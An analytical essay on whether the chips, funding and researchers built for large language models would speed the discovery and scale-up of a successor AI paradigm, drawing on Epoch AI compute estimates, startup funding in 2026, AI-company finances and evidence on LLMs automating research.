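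OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, nearly 8,000 times the total for the 2017 paper. GPT-4 took about 65 times as much as GPT-3. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, the largest training run of known size is xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 12 million times the 2017 total. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and more chips supplied much of the rest.

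GPT-3 came out nearly three years after the transformer paper, and ChatGPT followed two and a half years later. Alexander is therefore roughly right that most of the time between the paper and ChatGPT went on scaling. But OpenAI spent much of those last two and a half years learning to train a model on human feedback, so that it would answer questions instead of just continuing text. A successor might need a similar period of adjustment, and a bigger data center wouldn't remove it.

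Even the three years between the transformer paper and GPT-3 weren't spent waiting for better chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, announced in May 2017, a month before the transformer paper. A thousand V100s could have trained it in three or four months. Nobody tried this in 2017 because nobody yet had good reason to think such a large transformer would be worth the money. Researchers first had to build several intermediate models and find that each was better than the last.

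The developers of a successor would have to learn whether their own method improves with scale. They would probably learn this faster, since researchers now expect scale to help and companies have far more hardware for testing it. Still, the history of GPT-3 suggests that scaling up takes more than having enough chips.

### What the same work would take now

Epoch AI measures the world's AI hardware in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running. The five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the total. Epoch AI also estimates that five companies own 71% of the world's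 AI compute, but they rent much of it out.

The stock of AI chips is still growing fast. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts at about 1.7 million.

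The time a training run takes is

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times p \times u}$$

where *C* is the compute it needs, *N* the number of chips, *p* the peak speed of each chip, and *u* the fraction of that speed the chips actually reach. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that most training reaches 15% to 35% of the peak. With *u* at 25%, here is how long OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would need for each of the landmarks.

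| Training | Year | FLOP | Time on OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model in the transformer paper | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | A tenth of a second |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 12 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 13 hours |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 weeks |

These times are idealized because the fleet is spread over many sites and OpenAI used about half of it to serve customers. But a tenth of the fleet could still complete a run the size of GPT-4's in under six days and one the size of Grok 4's in four and a half months. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic, which could shorten these times.

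The final training run is also only a small part of the work. Denain and Wu calculated the share of three companies' spending on research and development compute that went to final training runs. It was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its rival MiniMax. The companies spent the rest on experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models they never released.

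If developing a successor the size of Grok 4 took ten times as much compute in total as its final training run, as OpenAI's share implies, it would occupy the whole fleet for nearly five months. That estimate may be too high, because the spending covers everything a company tried in a year, including work unrelated to the models it released.

In terms of raw calculation, Alexander's claim holds up well for a successor that needs about as much compute as today's largest models, but it would fail for one that needed much more. A training run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's would have occupied every AI chip operating in the world at the end of 2025 for about five months, which no company could have arranged. Developers of such a successor would have to wait for more chips or make the method more efficient.

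### Would a successor run on the same machines?

The buildings and electricity supply would serve any kind of AI. They are a large part of what companies have built, since the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The chips' usefulness would depend on what computations the successor requires.

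Most chips used for language models are flexible. When a reader of *Foom & Doom 1* asked Steven Byrnes whether graphics processors (GPUs) would suit a very different kind of AI, he pointed out that Nvidia's chips were originally for graphics, and that people already use them for many algorithms that aren't deep neural networks. He doesn't think GPUs would be the best chips for the next paradigm, but he expects them to work well enough after some effort on the software. Google's TPUs are more specialized, but they are good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which nearly all neural networks require. A few designs are much narrower, such as the chip the startup Etched announced in 2024, which can run only transformers.

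The count of H100-equivalents can still mislead, because it measures dense 8-bit arithmetic, the kind LLMs mostly need. A method that required 16-bit numbers would get about half as much computation from an H100, and one that spent most of its time fetching scattered numbers from memory could get far less. Another reader of Byrnes's post argued that the brain excels at this kind of memory access, and cited a chatbot's estimate, which the reader hadn't checked, that matching one brain would take 5,000 modern GPUs. Even if that estimate is right, the chips running at the end of 2025 could have matched about 3,200 brains.

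In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" to describe how a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were held back for decades, until researchers found that chips made for video games ran them well. A successor to LLMs might be held back now because it runs poorly on existing chips. Those chips would then do little to speed it up, and its inventors would need new ones, which take years to design and manufacture.

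But researchers test ideas on the chips they have, so they are also less likely to discover an idea that runs badly on a GPU. If someone does find a successor in the next ten years, existing hardware will probably be able to run it. The hardware lottery is therefore a better reason to expect a late discovery than to expect a slow scale-up.

The fast networks between chips are valuable only if a method can divide its work among them. Transformers do this well because they can process all the words of a training text at once, whereas the leading earlier design, the LSTM, had to take them in order. Amdahl's law gives the general limit. If a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *N* chips can speed it up by at most

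$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

If 1% of the work must be done in sequence, even 100,000 chips can't work more than 100 times as fast as one. This could be a serious problem for a system that learns continually, if each lesson depends on the one before. Its developers might have to run many copies at once and find a way to combine what the copies learn.

Only some of the software would carry over. Barnett's list of innovations includes ZeRO, which splits the memory that training requires across many chips and would be useful for almost any large neural network. It also includes FlashAttention, which speeds up the transformer's attention mechanism and would be useless to a successor that didn't use attention. Engineers have spent years on both kinds of tools, and a new method would run slower than its number of calculations suggests until someone wrote the tools it lacked.

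### How much compute do new methods need?

The hardware could also help people find the successor, if proving a new method takes a lot of compute. Barnett looked at 36 innovations in the pre-training of two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Nine needed almost none, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more than eight H100s.

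Barnett asked whether governments could slow AI by limiting compute, and concluded that limits alone probably wouldn't slow it much. His results also suggest that a shortage of chips doesn't hold up most new ideas. A university laboratory can afford eight H100s. For discoveries like these, another large data center would mainly let more people test ideas at the same time.

However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical one of these innovations in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the experiments would cost about $1.7 million to $3.4 million. That is cheap for a large company but more than most academic groups can spend on one idea.

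Barnett's figures also leave out a lot, as he acknowledges. They exclude the failures that came before published successes, and often the later work to check that an idea still helps in a much larger model. This last omission matters because of a study that came out four months after his.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding others from the literature brought the total reduction to less than a factor of 100.

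Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 350.

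This follows from the scaling law in the first section if the two designs have different exponents. Suppose the old method's loss falls toward the floor as $C^{-\alpha}$ and the new one's falls toward the same floor as $C^{-\alpha'}$, with $\alpha'$ larger. The old method then needs $f(C)$ times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss, where

$$f(C) = k\,C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}$$

and *k* is a constant. If the exponents were 0.08 and 0.10, for example, the advantage would quadruple with every thousandfold increase in *C*.

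A researcher who tried the transformer only on tiny models would have seen a useful improvement but missed most of its value. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might look worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. If the successor is one of these, someone may already have tested it and given up. Today's hardware would then speed up its discovery as well as its development, because a company with a million H100s could repeat the test at the size of GPT-3 in about 20 minutes.

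There is some evidence that advantages grow with scale, but it is not conclusive. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 figure, fitted statistical models to past results and found that changes in the exponents had contributed very little. Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect directly, which is better evidence, but they extrapolated a long way from small models. They also warn that the exact factors are sensitive to the exponents they measured, and that more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better.

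*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of its result, in which better algorithms increase an AI's capabilities only if there is enough training compute to use them. A sudden leap in algorithms then can't produce an arbitrarily large advance until developers have accumulated enough compute. If LLMs plateaued after developers had spent years building hardware, they would already have a great deal of compute, so a better algorithm could produce large advances much sooner after its invention than the transformer did.

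### What more chips can't shorten

New methods tend to fail in new ways at each scale. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models and less on data. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 study. Correcting the advice took two years, even though it concerned the most closely studied design in AI. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the correction was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute.

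They also had trouble with an older training algorithm, finding it "nearly impossible" to scale up a transformer if it processed more than 128 examples at a time. They note that the field took many years to learn how best to scale transformers, and that another design might require similar effort.

Alexander's claim that a successor would scale up "quickly" seems too optimistic. The transformer took three years to reach the size of GPT-3, even though suitable chips were available almost from the start. A successor would have much more hardware and more experienced engineers, but it would have unfamiliar faults, and each full-sized attempt could take months. One to three years is a reasonable guess for the scale-up if the method runs well on existing chips and has enough data.

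Collecting data could take longer. Developers could start training LLMs on text already on the internet, but a system that builds a world model from experience might need video together with a record of what someone did and what happened next. Ordinary video shows a hand picking up a cup but not how hard it grips. Startups now pay for videos of chores filmed with head-mounted cameras, but these lack that information too.

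Robots also have to learn in real time. A company can partly make up for this by running many at once, since 1,000 robots working day and night would gather 20 years of experience in about a week. But adding robots doesn't help when each attempt has to build on the result of the last, and it gets expensive if they break things. Simulation is faster, but its value depends on how accurately the simulator models the real world.

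These limits apply most clearly to the kind of AI that LeCun wants to build, which would understand the physical world. AGI would not need robots if it learned mental work from text, video and software. Byrnes thinks some existing simulated environments and free access to the internet, especially YouTube, would probably be enough. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a reader objected that a human brain needs 5 to 15 years of training, with much help from adults, and that no child raised without people has turned out brilliant. Byrnes replied that clever, energetic people with a library can teach themselves almost anything.

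His reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because those people first learned to speak and read from others. But an AI with internet access wouldn't have to learn in isolation either, and existing LLMs could answer its questions at any hour. So if the system can learn from teachers the way a child does, a lack of them is unlikely to cause a long delay.

### Could a successor fit on one graphics card?

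Byrnes doubts that large data centers will matter at all. He guesses that human-level, human-speed AGI will need only about one consumer gaming card, both to run and to train from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train LLMs in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP if GPT-4 is the comparison. He thinks researchers would in practice use at least ten H100s. At the speed assumed above, ten would finish the training in about three months.

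If he is right, there will hardly be a second stage. A small group could turn an obscure idea into AGI without raising money or renting a data center, and tens of thousands of people and organizations could copy the result. Halting data center construction would not delay AGI.

Byrnes says his estimate rests largely on his opinions about what calculations the brain performs, and he refers readers to his earlier writing rather than defending it in the post. He does argue against ruling it out, because different learning methods can have very different relationships between compute and performance, as LSTMs and transformers do. That makes today's LLMs a poor guide to how much compute a successor would need, but it could as easily need more as less.

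One commenter thought a successor could not run on a single gaming card because the card would have too little memory. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. At one parameter per connection and one byte per parameter, the model would need 100 terabytes, while Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 gigabytes. Even under the commenter's most generous assumptions, a hundredth as many parameters at two bits each, the model would need about 250 gigabytes, or eight gaming cards.

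This is a good objection to the claim about a single card, though nobody knows how many parameters it would take to match one connection in the brain. It weakens the rest of Byrnes's view less. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the generous version would fit easily on ten of them. The full 100 terabytes would fit on 1,250, fewer than one in ten thousand of the H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025.

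Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection. He expects the first version of any new paradigm to be crude and to work only with enormous amounts of compute. He argues that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less than 32 H100s' worth of compute would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a better-equipped group had built powerful AI.

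Byrnes answered that a half-finished version of the brain's algorithm wouldn't do anything impressive, so its developers would be nearly done by the time anyone noticed. Another commenter argued that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which must have been useful, so an incomplete copy should be useful too. Someone else replied that the order of the steps matters. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

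The evolutionary argument supports Greenblatt, but not decisively, because an animal's brain can be useful to the animal without being useful to a company. If he is right, the hardware built for LLMs could bring AGI forward by years. He suggests that an early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by his estimate. That is less than xAI used for Grok 4, and OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied it in about eight days. Without such a fleet, developers would have to make the method more efficient first. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute LLMs need for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would take more than six years.

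## Would money and researchers move to a successor?

Chips built for LLMs would speed up work on a successor only if someone paid to use them for that work and had researchers with ideas to test. If LLMs plateau, the money and the researchers could move to other approaches or leave AI altogether.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander predicts a quick switch, with only a "few months of confusion" while companies try ideas they already have. A critic could instead expect a crash in which investors realize that LLMs will never become what they paid for and stop funding the search for a successor too. AI research lost much of its funding in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, after earlier methods failed to do what researchers had promised.

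### Money already going to alternatives

A quick switch is more plausible if alternatives already have staff, computers and early results when LLMs reach their limit. Investors funded several such alternatives in 2026. The amounts below come from Transformer, except where they concern AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence. The AMI Labs amounts come from Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and the Ineffable Intelligence amounts come from Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026).

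| Company | Raised in 2026 | What it is building |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | AI that learns by trial and error, without human data |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | World models that predict in abstract terms and can plan |
| World Labs | $1 billion | World models that generate interactive scenes |
| Odyssey | $310 million | World models that simulate physical surroundings |
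| Unreasonable Labs | $13.5 million | LLMs combined with symbolic reasoning, for science |

AMI Labs is Yann LeCun's company. Many video models predict the next frame pixel by pixel. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into a summary that omits unnecessary detail, then predicts how the summary will change. A system built this way could test actions in its world model before taking them. A robot running an early version from Meta moved objects it had never seen, but this kind of planning still works only for short, specific tasks.

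David Silver, the founder of Ineffable Intelligence, led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind and worked on AlphaZero. He wants to extend AlphaZero's way of learning far beyond games. The company has no product yet, but it has arranged to use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud, according to Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. So at least one would-be successor to LLMs will run on the same kind of hardware as LLMs do.

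Odyssey's backers include Amazon and the investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". GPT-2 came out in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, so even an enthusiast places these models at an early stage.

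Unreasonable Labs departs less from LLMs, because its system includes one. The company says the system suggested a 3D-printed material patterned on a butterfly's wing, but Claude Opus 4.8 suggested something similar when Transformer's writer and editor gave it the same problem.

The five companies raised about $3.5 billion in total. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so that money would cover them for about 18 days. Some of the funding may also have less to do with new ideas than it appears. In March, AMI Labs' own chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding.

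A billion dollars pays for many experiments but might not pay for a full-scale successor. At the speed and prices assumed in the last section (a quarter of the chips' peak, and $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour), a training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 560 million chip-hours and costs $840 million to $1.7 billion. If that run accounted for 10% to 23% of the compute bill, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole project would cost about $4 billion to $18 billion. A company whose successor worked at small scale would need to raise much more money or find a rich partner, which would probably be easy during a boom and much harder after a crash.

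If Steven Byrnes is right about the brain, however, a crash would hardly matter. The training run he has in mind, of about 2 × 10²² FLOP, would cost less than $70,000.

### Researchers who have already moved

Some prominent researchers have not waited for LLMs to reach a limit. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures. Computer scientist Louis Castricato began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying LLMs, according to the Associated Press's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

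In July, Rich Sutton left Keen, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start his own. He wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses (Constantin 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). One known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a network learned before. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton called it "totally curable" and said LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

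Only some of these moves suggest that people are abandoning LLMs. Sutton and Silver have been committed to reinforcement learning for decades, so their moves reflect little change of opinion. And not all new laboratories work on alternatives. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion in December for Discovery Loop, according to the news feed AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Discovery Loop's stated aim is to speed up science with AI, and it could well use LLMs to do so.

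Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Now, he says, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". LLMs kept improving rapidly in 2026, so the age of scaling may not be over. But he could still be right that new ideas matter more than they did before, and that researchers can test them on the computers bought for scaling.

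The heads of some leading LLM companies are already preparing for a limit. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that AGI may need "one or two more breakthroughs" (Kahn 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). The missing abilities he listed were learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He also gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, through systems not quite like today's. This supports Alexander's view that companies will have ideas ready when scaling fails. It is weaker support for his "few months", because companies can know which abilities are missing without knowing how to supply them.

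### How a limit could end the boom

In June LeCun warned that AI companies face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). LeCun has an interest in saying so, since his company, AMI Labs, is selling an alternative. But a crash could also hurt AMI Labs, which raised its money without any plans for revenue.

Prices have since fallen. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its revenue still grew by 47%, to $17 billion, down from 144% growth the quarter before. The payments company Ramp, which tracks spending at more than 85,000 US businesses, found that spending by the heaviest AI spenders peaked in July, according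 to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Ramp data also show that customers are using more AI but spending no more on it, because cheap open models have pulled prices down, according to 赵 (Zhao) in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, published by the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn.

All this happened while LLMs were improving rapidly. A crash could therefore come before LLMs reach any technical limit, because competition prevents companies from charging enough.

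Anthropic's November 2 filing shows how much depends on continued growth. The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The obligations are looser than the total suggests, because $213.8 billion are conditional or can be terminated, and some payments run until 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

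If Anthropic could not pay its bills, other companies would lose money too. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company that bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic, and has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Either side can cancel that contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could stop paying quickly and SpaceX would lose the income.

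CoreWeave and other specialist cloud companies have borrowed tens of billions of dollars because they expect demand for their computers to grow very rapidly for years, according to the financial writer Henry Blodget (2026) in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*. He described their shares as "collapsing" in October, when interest rates were also rising. A plateau in LLMs would further worry lenders who were already nervous.

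Anthropic itself would survive for a while. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of operating expenses at the third quarter's rate, even with no revenue. Its adjusted operating margin was 15%, but that leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges. With those included, it had an operating loss of $567 million.

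If language models stalled, competitors would catch up with the leading models and push prices down toward the cost of running them. But companies could also stop paying to develop ever larger models, which might make the existing ones very profitable. This is a problem for Alexander's story, because the savings would come from cutting the research budget, which the search for a successor depends on. A company struggling to pay its debts might prefer to keep the savings.

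### What would survive a crash

A crash would bankrupt some owners of AI hardware, but the hardware would still work. The world's AI chips use about two-thirds of a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each H100-equivalent costs about 7 cents an hour. Staff, buildings and repairs add to that, but lenders who seized a data center would do better to rent it out cheaply than to switch it off.

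If the price of an H100 fell to 50 cents an hour, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $280 million, and the whole project would cost $1.2 billion to $2.9 billion. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence each raised nearly enough in 2026 to cover the low end of that range, though they may have spent some of it by then. A crash would make it harder for a successor's developers to raise money, but they would also need much less of it.

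These bargains would not last. Companies usually write off AI chips over about five or six years, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. A crash would slow this turnover by reducing the production of new chips, but chips bought in 2026 would be little help to someone who discovered a successor in 2035. The buildings and power connections would last longer.

Trained people would also still be available, though some would leave AI for other work. They would have experience running large experiments, which was scarce in 2017. It is hard to guess how many would stay in research, especially since many entered the field during the boom.

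Some funders would also keep their income. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and it supported DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning for years before ChatGPT. It could keep paying for a search for a successor that a startup would have to abandon. Nvidia and AMD would be less dependable, because much of their business depends on the LLM boom. Their stakes in alternatives give them some protection if LLMs fail, but they might have little left to invest after a crash.

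### Have LLMs held up their successor?

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. He said its success led companies to stop publishing their best research, and that LLMs "sucked the oxygen out of the room" by drawing in money and people that would otherwise have gone to other ideas.

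LeCun makes a similar complaint. At Davos in January, he said of Silicon Valley, "They're all digging the same trench," and called the industry "completely LLM-pilled". He said Meta's exclusive focus on LLMs was one of his reasons for leaving. He also moved his research to another city. In *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, Fortune's Dave Smith (2025) quotes him as saying that for this kind of research "you have to go outside the Valley—to Paris".

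DeepMind's history also fits the complaint. Much of its best-known early research was on reinforcement learning agents, but after ChatGPT it hurried to catch up with OpenAI on LLMs. Silver stayed until 2026, then left to pursue reinforcement learning elsewhere.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Joel Klinger and colleagues, 2020) found that the range of topics in AI papers had stopped widening, and that research involving companies covered fewer topics than academic research did. This data is old and was published two years before ChatGPT, so LLMs can't have started the narrowing. The rise of deep learning is a better explanation, but the success of LLMs could have narrowed the field further.

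Chollet's figure of five to ten years is hard to defend because nobody can observe what researchers would have done without LLMs. It also leaves out how LLMs helped the field grow. Before ChatGPT, it would have been hard to raise a billion dollars for a company with no plans for revenue. A growing field can do more work on alternatives to LLMs even if they get a smaller share of its effort. If the share of researchers working on alternatives fell from 100% to 20% while the field grew tenfold, twice as many people would be working on them.

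His point about secrecy is probably stronger. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3. A company that found something comparable today would have good reason to keep it secret. Other groups would then have to rediscover it, which would slow its spread. But the discoverer might already have the chips to scale it up alone, and outsiders would have less warning.

If Chollet is right that LLMs absorb most of the field's effort, even a crash could speed up the search for a successor. Suppose 90% of AI research is on LLMs and a crash eliminates two-thirds of all AI research. If everyone who remained worked on alternatives, the effort on alternatives would more than triple, from 10% of the old total to 33%. If only half of them did, it would still rise by two-thirds. But if LLMs took up only half of research before the crash, the effort on alternatives would fall from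 50% to 33% even if everyone who remained worked on them. So the more LLMs have crowded out other work, the weaker the argument that a crash would delay a successor.

### What decides between a switch and a crash

The difference matters most if several advances are missing. The table again assumes one advance like the transformer every nine years on average, and also that the rate of discovery is proportional to the effort on alternatives. The second assumption probably exaggerates the effect of money, since research groups often duplicate each other's work.

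| Effort on alternatives, compared with the usual level | Chance within ten years, one advance needed | Three needed in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 89% | 38% |
| The same | 67% | 10% |
| A quarter for three years, then the same | 58% | 6% |
| Half | 43% | 2% |
| A quarter | 24% | 0.3% |

If only one advance is missing, a short crash makes only a modest difference. A critic who relies on a crash to keep a successor from arriving must therefore assume that the crash lasts most of the decade or that several advances are missing.

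How soon money would move to a successor after a plateau depends largely on whether existing LLMs remain profitable. If they do, companies can pay their debts and still afford research, and they will want something new to sell once rivals have caught up. The figures for late 2026 are inconclusive. Customers are using more AI and Anthropic's revenue is still growing, but falling prices and expensive compute have reduced its margins.

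The speed at which LLMs reach their limit also matters. A sudden stall would be hard to deny, which would give companies a clear reason to try something else, but it could frighten lenders before anyone had time to adjust. A gradual slowdown would strain finances less, and companies could move researchers over several years while LLM revenue still covered their costs. However, they might waste those years hoping that the next model would restore the old pace.

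Early results from the alternatives could prevent a crash in investment. If JEPA or Silver's learners had already beaten LLMs at something valuable, investors disappointed by LLMs could fund those instead. Without such results, the confusion could easily last a few years rather than a few months.

LLMs could also have a ceiling but keep improving below it. If they kept getting better at programming and mathematics but never learned continually, they could stay profitable for a long time, with no switch to a successor and no crash. Most of the money and researchers would stay with LLMs, and the search for a successor would depend on the startups and on side research at the large companies.

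## Could language models help to find their own successor?

LLMs now do a large part of a researcher's work, so people looking for a successor have help that earlier AI researchers didn't. An LLM doesn't have to be AGI to help. It might work out how to build a system that learns from experience even if it can't learn that way itself, just as Deep Blue's engineers built a machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, though they could not have beaten him themselves.

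Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that even if scaling doesn't automatically solve continual learning, a scaled-up LLM "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher". He doubts that this will happen soon. But if it did, AGI could arrive about as early as people who believe in LLMs expect, even if LLMs themselves are a dead end.

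### Which parts of research can LLMs do?

Research on AI involves proposing an idea, writing code to test it, running experiments and judging the results. LLMs are best at the coding and experiments. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, Raffel writes that an LLM can code an experiment, set up existing methods for comparison, monitor running jobs, find bugs and analyze the results. He has heard that LLMs are not as good at coming up with ideas, though he suspects this may soon change.

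OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. In September it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up.

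Anthropic reported that by August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). In September, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure depends on how Anthropic decides who is leading a piece of work, but even by its own count, Claude doesn't lead most of the work.

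None of these figures measures how much faster the companies make discoveries. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's, and someone still has to deal with what the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. OpenAI also expects overall progress to increase less than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

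Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to chips. Suppose coding and running experiments take up 60% of the time spent on a project, and LLMs do that part ten times as fast. The whole project goes only 2.2 times as fast, because the other 40% takes as long as before. Even if LLMs did their part instantly, the speed-up would be 2.5. This calculation assumes researchers do the same experiments as before. If coding becomes almost effortless, they can also try ideas they would once have dismissed as too much work, and this benefit isn't included in the calculation.

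An independent measurement would help, since people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people probably still misjudge how much AI speeds them up. METR had inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has good evidence that LLMs do a lot of the work inside AI companies, but no reliable figure for how much they speed up research.

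### Can LLMs supply the ideas?

The best evidence on ideas comes from theoretical computer science. If you know the price of each possible cable link between a set of towns, the cheapest set of links that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. For decades, researchers wanted a method that always finds it in linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. They had a linear-time method that relied on random choices, but their best method without randomness was slower by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist.

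Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) closed that tiny gap on November 23 in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify the work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes this statement in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* and mentions that his wife, Dana, had spent about two years on the problem.

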